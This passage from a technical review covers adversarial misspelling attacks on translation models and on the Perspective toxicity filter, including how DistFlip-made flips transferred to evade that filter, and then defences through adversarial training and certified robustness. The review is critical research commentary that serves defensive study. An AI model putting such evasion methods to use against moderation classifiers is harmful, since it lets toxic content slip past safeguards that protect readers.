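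Attacks developed on the imitation worked on Google's translator about twice as often as attacks developed on an ordinary transformer trained on public data, which worked only 8.8% of the time. Keeping a model's parameters secret therefore gives only partial protection. These attacks changed tokens, so the results don't show whether misspellings chosen for one character-level translator would work on another.

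*Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found that many of the successes reported for such attacks weren't translation errors. If an attacker deletes "working" from an English sentence or adds "sleeping" to it, a correct Chinese translation should lose or gain the corresponding word. The usual tests count these correct translations as successful attacks because they compare them with the reference translation of the original sentence.

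To measure how common this is, Wu and colleagues attacked an English-to-Chinese transformer on 1,418 news sentences and checked the source texts with a bilingual dictionary. They counted a removal as invalid if the original source contained a dictionary translation of the removed word but the attacked source did not. For insertions, they checked whether a translation of the new word had appeared in the source. The last column below combines their two figures.

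| Attack | Aim | Apparent success | Invalid share of successes | Success without invalid cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seq2Sick | Insert a word | 59.2% | 44.2% | 33.0% |
| Targeted Flips | Remove a word | 45.6% | 67.7% | 14.7% |
| Random replacement of 30% of tokens | Remove a word | 53.9% | 64.1% | 19.4% |

Random replacement appeared to beat the gradient-based Targeted Flips, and it stayed ahead after the correction, though it changed far more of the sentence.

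Wu and colleagues then proposed a stricter test, in which the attacker chooses a source word and may change only the other words. The attack succeeds if the output contains none of the chosen word's dictionary translations, and the attacked sentence should still be fluent and meaningful. With the transformer, Targeted Flips succeeded in 34.5% of cases and random replacement in 10.6%, so the gradient is clearly useful when the attacker can't succeed by deleting the word.

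Their own attack, TWGA, succeeded on 72.9% and changed about 12% of the tokens on average. For each position, it learns a set of probabilities for all possible tokens by adjusting them in small steps along the gradient, then converts the probabilities back into text. The loss includes scores from two language models to keep the sentence fluent.

These success rates are probably still too high. A dictionary doesn't list every acceptable translation, and a translator may reasonably leave a word out or rephrase it when the words around it change. TWGA's language models also encourage fluent sentences but don't guarantee them.

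Their objection applies to some misspellings more than others. By the dictionary check, an attack that turns "Psychotherapeut" into "Psy6hothearpeiut" has deleted the word, because no dictionary contains the new string. But a person can still read the original word in it, and would consider the translation "psychopath" wrong. "erkBkaSzeKLlWmrt" also fails the dictionary check, and a reader would not recognize the original word in it. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't report separate success rates for these two kinds of attack, so the share of their successes that a person would accept as mistranslations is unknown. It is probably highest for removals, which took fewer than two edits on average, and lowest for replacements far down the decoder's list.

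## Training translation models on gradient-chosen misspellings

Ebrahimi and colleagues also used adversarial training on their French, German and Czech translation models, to test whether choosing the misspellings with the gradient helps. They retrained each model in several ways, then measured BLEU on clean text and on several kinds of misspelled text.

### The training recipes

Their main baseline comes from Belinkov and Bisk, who trained on fully scrambled words (Rand), words with one keyboard typo each (Key) and real misspellings from a list (Nat).

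The combined method, Rand+Key+Nat, applies one of the three kinds of noise, chosen at random, to each sentence. The noisy sentences replace the clean ones and keep the same misspellings throughout training. Belinkov and Bisk combined the three because training on one kind of noise didn't prepare a translation model for the others. Their German model trained on Rand scored 33.56 BLEU on scrambled text but only 3.00 on keyboard typos.

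The gradient-based recipe is called FIDS-W, for flips, inserts, deletes and swaps, with W for white-box. For each batch of sentences, it makes one edit in every word using one-shot search. It uses each kind of edit in proportion to its frequency in natural misspellings, and uses the gradient to choose which letters to change and how. The four kinds of edit account for 64% of the natural misspellings in Czech, 70% in French and 80% in German, and single swaps are the rarest of the four in each language.

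The translator trains on both the clean and the misspelled sentences. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that it needed clean text to keep a good BLEU score on clean text, although some research on images had suggested training on attacked examples alone. FIDS-W produces new misspellings in every pass through the data, so they target the translator's weaknesses as these change. Training takes about three times as long as usual, which is roughly what one would expect if computing the attack, training on the clean text and training on the misspelled text each take a forward and a backward pass.

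FIDS-B (B for black-box) uses the same four edits in the same proportions but chooses them at random. The last recipe, Ensemble, takes half its misspelled examples from the gradient-based attack and half from Rand and Nat.

### Results

These are the BLEU scores for French. "Vanilla" is the translator trained only on clean text.

| Training | Clean | Natural misspellings | Scrambled words | Gradient-chosen edits | Average of six tests |
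|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 37.54 | 19.17 | 4.75 | 5.36 | 15.95 |
| FIDS-B | 34.48 | 21.59 | 6.82 | 13.60 | 22.92 |
| Rand+Key+Nat | 34.55 | 30.74 | 34.01 | 7.08 | 25.20 |
| FIDS-W | 37.15 | 23.65 | 7.78 | 31.94 | 27.40 |
| Ensemble | 37.81 | 30.27 | 34.42 | 30.01 | 32.30 |

The average also includes tests on keyboard typos and random FIDS edits. The paper's average for Vanilla appears to be wrong, since the six scores average 14.30. The other averages are correct, and correcting Vanilla's doesn't change the order of the five models.

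The five models rank in the same order by average score in French, German and Czech, although Ensemble's lead over FIDS-W is smaller in Czech (2.1 points) than in French (4.9) or German (4.3).

Rand+Key+Nat does well on the noise it was trained on but hardly better than Vanilla on gradient-chosen edits, and in Czech it does no better (5.89 against 5.93). FIDS-W loses only five or six points to these edits, even though they misspell every word.

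FIDS-W also helps with some noise that it didn't train on. In French, it raises the BLEU score on keyboard typos from 12.12 to 31.18, presumably because a keyboard typo is a kind of flip. The improvement on natural misspellings is smaller. FIDS-W recovers about a quarter of the BLEU that Vanilla loses to them in French, just under a third in German and a sixth in Czech.

The models trained on Nat score much higher on natural misspellings, but they have already seen many of the test misspellings in training. Belinkov and Bisk used the same list for training and testing, and the German list covers only 1,344 words, with an average of 2.5 misspellings each. FIDS-W wasn't trained on that list, so its smaller gain is better evidence that it can handle unfamiliar typos.

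FIDS-W barely helps with scrambled words. One edit leaves most of a word's letter sequences intact, so the translator can keep relying on them, whereas scrambling destroys nearly all of them. Belinkov and Bisk found that each filter in a model trained on scrambled words gave almost equal weight to all the positions it covered, so it mostly ignored letter order. FIDS-W does little to train a translator to ignore letter order.

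FIDS-W scores only slightly lower on clean text, losing 0.4 points in French, nothing in German and 0.9 in Czech, while Rand+Key+Nat loses 2.6 to 4.2 points. The most likely reason is that FIDS-W also trains on clean sentences.

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that Ensemble performs best "by a wide margin", but its lead over Rand+Key+Nat comes entirely from two of the six tests in the average. Those two use FIDS edits, which Rand+Key+Nat never trained on. Over the other four, Ensemble and Rand+Key+Nat average within 0.1 points of each other in every language (32.97 and 33.03 in French). The lead is still useful because random FIDS edits resemble ordinary typos, and Rand+Key+Nat scores only 12.05 on them in French.

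### How much the gradient contributes

The closest comparison is between FIDS-B and FIDS-W, which use the same kinds of edit. On random FIDS edits in French, they score almost the same, 32.62 and 32.72. On gradient-chosen edits, FIDS-W scores much higher. It also leads by 1.4 to 2.1 points on natural misspellings and by 1.8 to 2.7 points on keyboard typos, depending on the language. Ebrahimi and colleagues see this as support for their view that training on harder examples also protects against milder noise.

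The two recipes may differ in more than their use of the gradient. FIDS-W includes clean text in training and uses new misspellings in every pass. The paper describes FIDS-B as similar to the approach of Belinkov and Bisk, which does neither. If FIDS-B follows that approach closely, these differences could explain FIDS-B's lower scores on clean text and some or all of the small gaps on natural misspellings and keyboard typos.

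Later work suggests that random edits can do well under better conditions. In *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019) trained a transformer with the same kind of convolutional character encoder on TED talks in the same three languages. They left 60% of the words unchanged and applied each of the four edits to 10%, with new noise in every pass. This table shows their BLEU scores on clean text and on text with as many natural misspellings as their lists allowed. The last two columns show the share of the BLEU loss from natural misspellings that each kind of training recovered.

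| Source language | Clean, before and after | Misspelled, before and after | Recovered by random edits | Recovered by FIDS-W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.61, 39.94 | 11.48, 19.43 | 28% | 24% |
| German | 34.20, 33.53 | 12.49, 23.34 | 50% | 31% |
| Czech | 27.48, 27.09 | 16.64, 18.91 | 21% | 16% |

Random edits recovered a larger share in every language, and clean scores changed by less than a point. The two studies used different translators, so this doesn't prove that random edits are better. The results show that a translator can become much more robust to ordinary typos without using the gradient, and that mixing in clean text may be enough to preserve translation quality on clean text.

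The effect of training depended on the kind of edit. Karpukhin and colleagues found that training on deletions alone raised the German score on misspelled text by 4.9 points, while training on substitutions (flips) alone lowered it by 0.5. Removing deletions from the full mix lowered the score by 8.4 points, while removing swaps lowered it by only 0.3. They suggest that deletions and insertions help because they change the distances between letters, which makes the filters more robust to shifted patterns. Belinkov and Bisk used neither edit in their synthetic noise, which may be why it didn't make their models robust to natural misspellings.

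### How hard the white-box test is

The strongest argument for training on gradient-chosen misspellings is therefore that it protects against gradient-chosen attacks. But the test uses the same one-shot attack as the training, with the same proportions of each kind of edit. Ebrahimi and colleagues don't test any of the retrained translators against attacks that use greedy or beam search.

An attacker who uses these searches can put several edits into one word, as in "Psy6hothearpeiut", but FIDS-W trains only on words with a single edit. It's also unclear whether the retrained translators resist attacks on a chosen word. A translator could keep a high BLEU score on misspelled text and still turn "therapist" into "psychopath", since one wrong word has little effect on the score for a whole test set.

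The models are also tested on different text, because Ebrahimi and colleagues build each white-box test set from the kind of text the model was trained on. For the model trained on Rand, they scramble the words first and then add the gradient-chosen edits. For Vanilla, FIDS-W and Ensemble, they start from clean text. They consider this fair because the models were trained on different data, but models trained on random noise then have to translate text with both kinds of errors.

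This probably doesn't change the conclusion for Rand+Key+Nat, which scores 12.05 even on random FIDS edits, far below FIDS-W's 31.94 on gradient-chosen ones. The result for FIDS-B is harder to interpret because, by the same rule, its white-box test adds a gradient-chosen edit to words that already contain a random one. FIDS-B scores 32.62 with the random edits alone and 13.60 with both. Some of that drop may come from the second edit in each word rather than from the gradient, so the 18-point gap between FIDS-B and FIDS-W probably overstates the benefit of gradient-based training.

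Another concern is gradient masking, which could also affect the retrained news classifier. After FIDS-W training, gradient-chosen edits do barely more damage than random ones, with a difference of less than one BLEU point in each language. The translator may no longer have serious weaknesses to single edits, or it may still have weaknesses that the gradient at the clean text no longer reveals. Trying many edits to each sentence and keeping those with the highest true loss could show which is the case, as could attacking the translator with misspellings chosen for a different model, but the paper includes neither test.

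Some evidence suggests that one-shot training can help against a stronger attack. In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel and colleagues trained a word-based LSTM translator on sentences with three misspelled words, all chosen from one gradient, then tested it with an attack that chose the three words one after another. The training reduced the drop in translation score caused by this attack from 24 or 25%, depending on the language, to 16 or 17%. Training on unrestricted word replacements gave no protection against misspellings.

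This training took less than twice as long as normal training. Even when the training data included no clean sentences, the chrF score on clean text fell by less than half a point, probably because most words in each sentence were still intact. The result may not carry over to character-based translators. A word-based model treats most misspellings as unknown words, so it may simply have become better at translating sentences with missing words.

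### Later work on noisy text

Later character-level translators have mostly used random noise, and less of it. Tsiamas, Dale and Costa-jussà (2025), in *Improving Language and Modality Transfer in Translation by Character-level Modeling*, trained a character-level encoder for 75 languages and added noise to one sentence in eight. In those sentences, the chances of deleting a character, replacing it, or adding a new one were 0.25% each, so a sentence of 100 characters would get less than one edit on average. The encoder also had to translate speech, so they meant the noise to imitate the mistakes of a speech recognition system and tuned it to match that system's error rate.

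The best amount of training noise depends on how corrupted the model's input will be. *Neural Machine Translation for Coptic-French* (2025) tested several amounts, using deletions, swaps and lookalike characters to imitate damaged or badly scanned manuscripts. For one of its two base models, training with 10% noise worked best on lightly corrupted text, 50% on moderately corrupted text and 100% on the most heavily corrupted text. Models trained with less noise did better on clean text, but their scores fell more sharply as the noise in the text increased.

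Noise training also doesn't solve every problem with informal text. On Reddit posts, Karpukhin and colleagues' method barely changed BLEU, which went from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. They point out that such posts contain few misspellings, and that slang, new names and emoticons cause much of the difficulty.

Large translation models have become much more robust to random typos without special training. Peters and Martins (2024), in *Did Translation Models Get More Robust Without Anyone Even Noticing?*, compared a small French-to-English transformer with three larger models, all of which take word pieces as input. On clean text, the small model scored 89.21 and GPT-3.5 scored 89.45 on COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. They estimate that swapping two letters in every word would lower COMET scores by 66 points for the small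 model, 28 for the language model Tower, 21 for the multilingual translator NLLB and 6 for GPT-3.5.

Neither size nor training on many languages fully explains the difference. A 1.3-billion-parameter version of NLLB was nearly as robust as the 3.3-billion version, but another multilingual model of about the same size was almost as vulnerable as the small one. Robustness also varies by language. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that typos did more harm when the models translated into English than from English, especially when the source was a language with less training data and a non-Latin script, such as Armenian or Georgian.

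Peters and Martins also tested spelling correction before translation. With a large neural corrector, the small model gained more than 40 COMET points on English-to-French text when at least half the words contained errors, and correcting clean text lowered its score by at most 0.11 points. Correction made GPT-3.5's translations slightly worse. A corrector also avoids retraining the translator, which would save considerable computation for a large model if gradient-based training tripled the amount needed.

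These tests used random errors, so they don't show how well large translation models would handle misspellings chosen to cause mistranslations. The recent method closest to FIDS-W, by Cohen and colleagues, combines embedding noise with gradient-chosen character edits, but it is still unknown whether it helps with translation or against deliberate attacks.

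## The toxicity filter: an attack learned from HotFlip and used without gradients

Perspective, the toxicity filter that Hosseini and colleagues fooled with hand-made misspellings, returns a score for each comment but gives no access to the network behind it, so an attacker can't run HotFlip on it directly. Gil and colleagues instead ran HotFlip on a toxicity classifier of their own, trained a second network to imitate HotFlip's choices, and sent the misspelled comments this network produced to Perspective. They call the second network DistFlip because it distils HotFlip's slow search into a network that runs quickly and needs no gradients when it attacks.

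They also wanted to save time. HotFlip starts afresh on each text, so it learns nothing from the texts it has already attacked.

### Training the imitator

Gil and colleagues first trained their own classifier, the source model, on about 160,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages, 9.5% of them labelled toxic. A recurrent network processes each comment character by character in both directions, and an attention layer combines the results into one vector, which the model uses to compute the probability that the comment is toxic. The model's AUC was 96.5%, meaning it would score a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one 96.5% of the time.

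Next, they ran HotFlip on the 13,815 toxic comments in the training set, using only flips. The search continued until the source model gave the toxic label a probability below 0.15. Every flip became a training example containing the text before the flip, the position of the flip and the new character. If HotFlip changed "This article sucks" to "This article xucks" and then to "This article xuxks", the first example would pair the original text with position 14 and the letter x, and the second would pair "This article xucks" with position 16 and x.

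They trained three networks, each on examples from a different search. DistFlip-5 used 64,000 examples from HotFlip with a beam of 5, DistFlip-10 used 62,000 from HotFlip with a beam of 10, and DistFlip+ used 46,000 from HotFlip+, the slower search that checks candidates with the real model.

DistFlip is itself a recurrent network over characters. At each position, one small network computes a score for flipping the character there, and another computes a probability for each of the 96 possible new characters. A softmax turns the position scores into probabilities. If HotFlip flipped position j to character c, the training loss is

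−log p(j) − log qⱼ(c)

where p(j) is the probability that DistFlip gives to position j, and qⱼ(c) is the probability that it gives to c at that position. This loss treats HotFlip's choice as the only right answer. A different flip that would have done almost as much damage counts as a mistake.

To attack a comment, DistFlip picks the most probable position and the most probable replacement character at that position, makes the flip, and runs again on the edited text. Each flip takes one forward pass through DistFlip, regardless of the beam width used to generate its training examples.

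### Speed and quality on the source model

Gil and colleagues counted the flips each attacker needed to change the source model's prediction for toxic comments. They compared DistFlip with two simple attackers. One picks both the position and the new character at random. The other picks the position that gets the most weight in the source model's attention layer, then a random character. The table gives separate averages for the roughly 85% of comments that aren't mostly repeated profanity, with the reported times converted to seconds.

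| Attacker | Mean flips, all comments | Mean flips, the 85% | Approximate seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistFlip+ | 5.05 | 1.88 | 0.06 |
| DistFlip-10 | 7.5 | 2.27 | 0.09 |
| DistFlip-5 | 8.6 | 2.30 | 0.10 |
| Random flips | 56.0 | 24.57 | not reported |
| Attention, random character | 70.6 | 36.09 | not reported |

DistFlip+ was about 19 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of 5 and 39 times faster than HotFlip with a beam of 10. It needed slightly more flips than either over all comments, but fewer on the 85% (1.88 against about 2.2), even though it follows a single path and uses no gradients. This is probably because it learned from HotFlip+, which chooses better flips than ordinary HotFlip. It did worse on the comments full of repeated profanity, where the averages imply that it needed about 23 flips per comment, against about 18 for HotFlip with a beam of 10.

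The speed figures exclude the time needed to prepare DistFlip. Attacking 13,815 comments with HotFlip+ at its reported speed would take about 25 hours on the same graphics processor, and training DistFlip would take additional time. An attacker who used DistFlip instead of HotFlip with a beam of 10 would have to attack about 40,000 comments to recover those 25 hours.

A fast attack would also suit adversarial training, but DistFlip learned from attacks on one fixed model. It would probably become less effective as the classifier learned to resist its flips, and would then need retraining. Gil and colleagues don't test DistFlip in adversarial training.

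The random attacker is as weak a baseline here as in the translation experiments. The attention attacker did even worse than random flips, so it doesn't show how much of DistFlip's advantage comes from choosing the right position. It may have kept returning to the same few positions. The attention weight at a position is also a poor guide to how much the letter there matters, because the recurrent network has already mixed in information from the rest of the comment.

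### The test on Perspective

According to the README for the paper's code, *white 2 black*, the Perspective test took place in January 2019. Gil and colleagues took 136 random toxic comments from their validation set and used DistFlip+ to flip characters until the source model's toxicity probability fell below 0.5, which took an average of 5.0 flips per comment. The attack did not need to query Perspective, its target, to choose the flips or decide when to stop.

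The mean Perspective score fell from 0.9 to 0.67. Gil and colleagues count a score above 0.7 as toxic, below 0.3 as non-toxic, and anything in between as uncertain. The attack changed 42% of the comments from toxic to uncertain or non-toxic. With only 136 comments, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. DistFlip ran until each comment got past the source model, so more than half of the attacks that worked there failed on Perspective. Some may have failed because DistFlip stopped too early, since a comment that barely gets past one model can easily remain above another's threshold.

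The paper describes the 42% as misclassified, which is too strong, because a comment that drops from 0.72 to 0.69 would count as a success. The paper doesn't report how many comments fell below 0.3, but it lists seven attacked comments with their scores. Changing "sucks" to "xuxks" lowered one from 0.93 to 0.22, and changing "die" to "dke" lowered another from 0.82 to 0.32, which is still uncertain. Only three of the seven ended below 0.3, and one of the others was already uncertain before the attack, at 0.69. These examples make the attack look stronger than it was. Their mean score after the attack is 0.26, far below the 0.67 in the main test, and they come from DistFlip-10 instead of DistFlip+.

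How much an uncertain score helps the attacker depends on how a website uses it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which proposes a standard fact sheet for machine learning models, includes one for Perspective's toxicity classifier. This sheet lists support for human moderators as an intended use and rules out fully automated moderation. If a website blocks comments above 0.7 and publishes the rest, an uncertain score is enough to get a comment through. If it sends uncertain comments to a moderator, the attack fails as long as the moderator can still recognise the insult.

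People usually still recognized the attacked sentences as toxic. Gil and colleagues showed five annotators 150 sentences, some toxic, some non-toxic and some toxic but attacked by DistFlip-5. No annotator saw both versions of the same sentence. The annotators judged 89.8% of the unattacked toxic sentences and 87.6% of the attacked ones to be toxic. If the three groups were equal in size, this difference amounts to five or six judgements out of 250.

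This test fits its purpose better than the reader study for the news classifier, because an insult takes effect once the reader recognises it. But the paper gives no figure for the non-toxic sentences, so we can't tell how readily these annotators called any sentence toxic.

### Why the flips might transfer

An attack transfers when examples made for one model also fool another. The source model had a different design from Perspective's classifier, which the fact sheet describes as a convolutional network. Some weaknesses were therefore probably not specific to one kind of network.

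Their training data was similar, though. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, the team behind Perspective released the Wikipedia comments that Gil and colleagues used. The fact sheet lists comments from Wikipedia and the *New York Times* among Perspective's training data. Gil and colleagues' method calls for a source model trained on data like the target's, and Perspective's developers had published such data. Transfer could be weaker for a filter whose training data an attacker can't approximate. Wallace and colleagues faced that problem with commercial translators and trained their imitations on the translators' output.

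The experiment also doesn't show that DistFlip matters for transfer. An attacker who has trained a source model can run HotFlip on it and send the results to Perspective. Gil and colleagues don't report how well HotFlip's flips transfer, so the 42% may come entirely from the source model, with DistFlip adding only speed.

They also don't report how random flips would affect Perspective. In earlier tests by Hosseini and colleagues, hand-picked misspellings fooled Perspective without any gradient, but random ones worked less well, so those tests don't settle the question.

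A useful comparison would keep the words that DistFlip chose and flip random letters in them. The result would depend partly on how Perspective's network represented text, which the fact sheet doesn't specify. If the network treated words as units, almost any misspelling would work, so choosing the right word would matter far more than the right letter.

### Perspective after 2019

Perspective's model changed several times after the test. *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022) describes a version in which a multilingual BERT model was distilled into single-language convolutional networks. In *A New Generation of Perspective API*, Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) present a different design based on a network called Charformer. Charformer reads text as bytes, which in English correspond to single characters. At each position, it scores blocks of one to four bytes and averages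 them, weighted by their scores. It then halves the length of the sequence and passes it to a transformer. The network learns how to group characters instead of relying on a fixed vocabulary, which misspellings can disrupt.

Lees and colleagues tested a smaller version of this model on English comments in which they had replaced up to half of the characters with lookalikes. On clean text, it performed about as well as the existing Perspective model and two other networks. All four got worse as the share of replaced characters rose, but the new model did best at every level. After further training on text with 30% of its characters replaced, it recovered its original performance.

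They chose the replacements at random, so this test doesn't show how the model would handle flips chosen to fool it. The test also changed far more of the text than DistFlip's five flips per comment.

The new model went into service in December 2021, but only for ten languages that Perspective had not supported before. English stayed on its existing model, and Lees and colleagues planned to move the previously supported languages to the new one over time. Jigsaw states on its research page that Perspective uses the Charformer model but doesn't list the languages, so it is unclear whether English comments ever went through it.

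The scores for ordinary English text changed too. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) took about 100,000 text openings that other researchers had scored with Perspective by September 2020 and rescored them in February 2023. The number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a 46% reduction, though the paper gives it as 49%. Some of the changes corrected obvious errors, such as the score for "Are you developing an IoT product", which fell from 0.78 to 0.02.

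Jigsaw didn't let users choose a model version and had warned that scores might change without notice. The 42% therefore applies only to Perspective in January 2019, and later versions may have been easier or harder to fool. The drop from 0.9 to 0.67 is also hard to interpret. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Jigsaw scaled the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half non-toxic, so a score of 0.67 doesn't mean that two thirds of such comments on a real website would be toxic.

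Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* states that Perspective will run until December 31, 2026, and gives reduced demand for a standalone tool of this kind as one reason for closing it. Hartmann and colleagues have published Perspective scores for 5.9 million pieces of text so that researchers can keep studying it. The archive has no scores for new misspellings, so once the service closes, nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to run the missing comparison with random flips, even on the latest version.

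## Exhaustive search and certificates: what a gradient attack can miss

When HotFlip or DistFlip fails on a text, another misspelling may still fool the classifier, because the attacker tries only a small share of the possible edits. In Ebrahimi's timing test, for example, gradient-based search failed on about four in ten of the short texts where a single flip would have worked.

Accuracy under attack counts every failed attack as a success for the classifier, so it is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, the accuracy against the best possible attacker. Testing every allowed edit gives the exact figure. A proof method gives a lower bound, because it may fail on a text that no allowed edit would break. The worst-case accuracy therefore lies between the proven accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest known attack.

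### Testing every typo

In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) compared HotFlip attacks, exhaustive search and proofs of robustness on the same classifiers. They trained small character-level convolutional networks on AG's News and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), a set of film review sentences labelled positive or negative.

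To make exhaustive search feasible, they allowed only flips and gave each letter one possible replacement, a neighbouring key on an American keyboard. One of their examples is the negative sentence "you 've seen them a million times .", which has 26 letters. There are 26 ways to change one letter, 325 to change two and 2,600 to change three, so the sentence has 2,951 misspelled versions with up to three typos. If any lowercase letter could replace any other, there would be about 41 million, and the HotFlip attacker's alphabet is even larger.

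Longer texts have far more possible versions with typos. Exhaustive search over up to three typos takes 1.4 million forward passes for one SST sentence. For the longest AG's News item, it takes 260,282 passes with up to two typos and would take about 62 million with up to three, so Huang and colleagues stopped at two for that dataset.

In the example sentence, changing "seen" to "sern" made the classifier predict a positive review. HotFlip found no successful typo in that sentence, although testing all 26 single typos would have taken 26 forward passes. It also missed "tour" for "your" in "choose your reaction : a. ) that sure is funny !", which changed the prediction from positive to negative. The vocabulary rule in the original HotFlip experiments would have allowed "sern" but probably barred "tour", because "tour" is a common word.

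### How much attack accuracy overstates robustness

Huang and colleagues compared four kinds of training: on clean texts only, with random typos added, with HotFlip typos added, and with a loss based on the provable bounds described below. The attacker could make at most three typos on SST and two on AG's News.

| Training | SST: clean | SST: HotFlip attack | SST: exhaustive | AG: clean | AG: HotFlip attack | AG: exhaustive |
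|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean texts only | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| Random typos added | 79.8% | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.4% | 77.5% | 72.0% |
| HotFlip typos added | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| Provable bounds | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

On SST, exhaustive search reduces the accuracy of a HotFlip-trained classifier to 25.8%, even though its accuracy under the HotFlip attack is only about four points below its clean accuracy. About two thirds of the sentences that survived the attack had a harmful typo that HotFlip missed.

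HotFlip does much better on AG's News. After HotFlip training, accuracy under attack was only 3.9 points higher than exhaustive accuracy, close to the gap of at most 3.3 points in the 2020 experiment on the same dataset. The training raised exhaustive accuracy by 16.5 points but accuracy under attack by only 10.1, so the attack figures understate the benefit of the training.

Huang and colleagues link the larger gap on SST to the larger number of allowed edits. When they attacked word-based SST classifiers with synonyms, a sentence had at most 5,136 versions and the gap after HotFlip training was only 2.2 points. But those classifiers also used pretrained word vectors, so the number of edits may not be the only cause. The gap may also be larger on SST because the sentiment of a short sentence can depend on one word, while a news item usually contains several clues to its topic.

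Gradient masking could also have contributed. On SST, the gap between accuracy under the attack and under exhaustive search grew from 26 points to 49 after HotFlip training, which would be expected if the training made the gradient less informative, but on AG's News the gap shrank. Huang and colleagues give the attack's budget but not its beam width, so a wider search might have found some of the typos the attack missed.

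These results suggest treating the 69% attack success rate after retraining in the original HotFlip experiment as a minimum. That attacker could make many more edits and choose from the whole alphabet, so we can't use the gap on SST or AG's News to estimate how much higher the true rate would be.

### Interval bounds, step by step

Huang and colleagues use interval bound propagation to prove, without running the classifier on every version of the text, that no allowed typo changes the prediction. This method computes a range for each number in the network that holds whichever typos the attacker chooses.

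The proof starts with the text's embeddings, joined into one long list of numbers, which is a point in a high-dimensional space. Each version of the text with a single typo is another point. These points and the original are the corners of a simplex, a shape that contains every weighted average of its corners. Most points inside it don't correspond to any text, but a proof that covers the whole simplex also covers the real texts in it.

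For a budget of δ typos, the method moves each corner δ times as far from the original. If x is the original point and p is a version with one typo, the new corner is

x + δ(p − x)

The stretched shape contains every text with up to δ typos. For example, with δ = 2, suppose one typo adds the vector a to the original point x and another, at a different position, adds b. The text with both typos is at x + a + b, halfway between the stretched corners x + 2a and x + 2b.

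The first layer computes weighted sums of the embeddings and replaces negative results with 0, an operation called ReLU. A weighted sum over a simplex reaches its highest and lowest values at corners, so the method runs every corner through the first layer and records each unit's lowest and highest values.

Later layers receive only these ranges. To find the lowest possible value of a weighted sum, the method takes the low end of each input with a positive weight and the high end of each input with a negative weight. For the highest value, it does the reverse. If the lowest possible output score for the correct class is higher than the highest possible score for every other class, no allowed set of typos can change the prediction.

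Here is a tiny network with invented numbers. The text has two letters, with embeddings 1 and 2. One allowed flip changes the first embedding to 1.5, and another changes the second to 1. The first layer has two units:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2)

The score for the correct class is 2h₁ − h₂ + 1, and the score for the wrong class is h₂.

| Point | Embeddings | h₁ | h₂ | Correct class | Wrong class |
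|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| First flip | (1.5, 2) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Second flip | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Both flips | (1.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| First flip, stretched | (2, 2) | 4 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Second flip, stretched | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

With a budget of one flip, the corners are the first three points. They bound h₁ between 2 and 3.5 and h₂ between 1 and 2. The correct class therefore scores at least 2 × 2 − 2 + 1 = 3 and the wrong class at most 2, which proves that one flip cannot change the prediction.

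With a budget of two, the corners are the original text and the two stretched points. Now h₁ ranges from 1 to 4 and h₂ from 1 to 3, so the correct class could score as little as 2 × 1 − 3 + 1 = 0, and the wrong class as much as 3. The proof fails, although the table shows that the classifier gets all four real texts right. It fails because the network misclassifies the point (1, 0). No text has these embeddings, because the second letter has moved twice as far as the flip can move it.

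Ranges also don't capture how units vary together. A later layer's range may combine the lowest value of one unit with the highest value of another, even if no single text produces both. These errors accumulate from layer to layer, and Huang and colleagues tested only shallow networks.

### Training a classifier to be provable

For an ordinary classifier, the ranges are usually so wide that the proof fails on most texts. Huang and colleagues therefore trained networks to produce narrower ranges. They built a worst-case set of scores, with the lowest possible score for the correct class and the highest possible for every other class, and added the loss on these scores to the ordinary loss. They began training with the ordinary loss alone and gradually moved three quarters of the weight to the worst-case loss.

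This gave the best exhaustive accuracy on both datasets, 73.1% on SST and 87.1% on AG's News, with no measurable difference between accuracy under attack and accuracy under exhaustive search. Compared with training on clean texts only, it lowered clean accuracy by 5.6 points on SST and 1.9 points on AG's News. On AG's News, the bounds were very tight, so provable accuracy came close to exhaustive accuracy.

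The narrow set of typos probably makes verification easier, because training can shrink the simplex by giving a letter and its permitted neighbour similar embeddings. In their word-level experiments, Huang and colleagues verified many more texts when they used embeddings that place synonyms closer together. But if any character can replace any other, as in HotFlip, shrinking the simplex would make the embeddings of all characters similar, and the classifier could no longer tell words apart.

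### LipsLev: a limit on the damage from each edit

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) extended deterministic proofs to insertions and deletions. Interval bounds require a fixed text length, and the stretching step works only because the effects of flips at different positions add up. An insertion shifts all the later letters, so the effect of two insertions isn't the sum of their separate effects.

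Their method, LipsLev, instead limits how much the classifier's margin can change with each edit. The margin g is the correct class's score minus another class's score. LipsLev computes a number G, called a Lipschitz constant, such that

|g(S) − g(S′)| ≤ G · d(S, S′)

for any two texts S and S′, where d is the Levenshtein distance. The certified radius, which is the number of edits the prediction is guaranteed to survive, is then

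⌊g(S) / G⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. With more than two classes, the method computes this for each wrong class and takes the smallest result.
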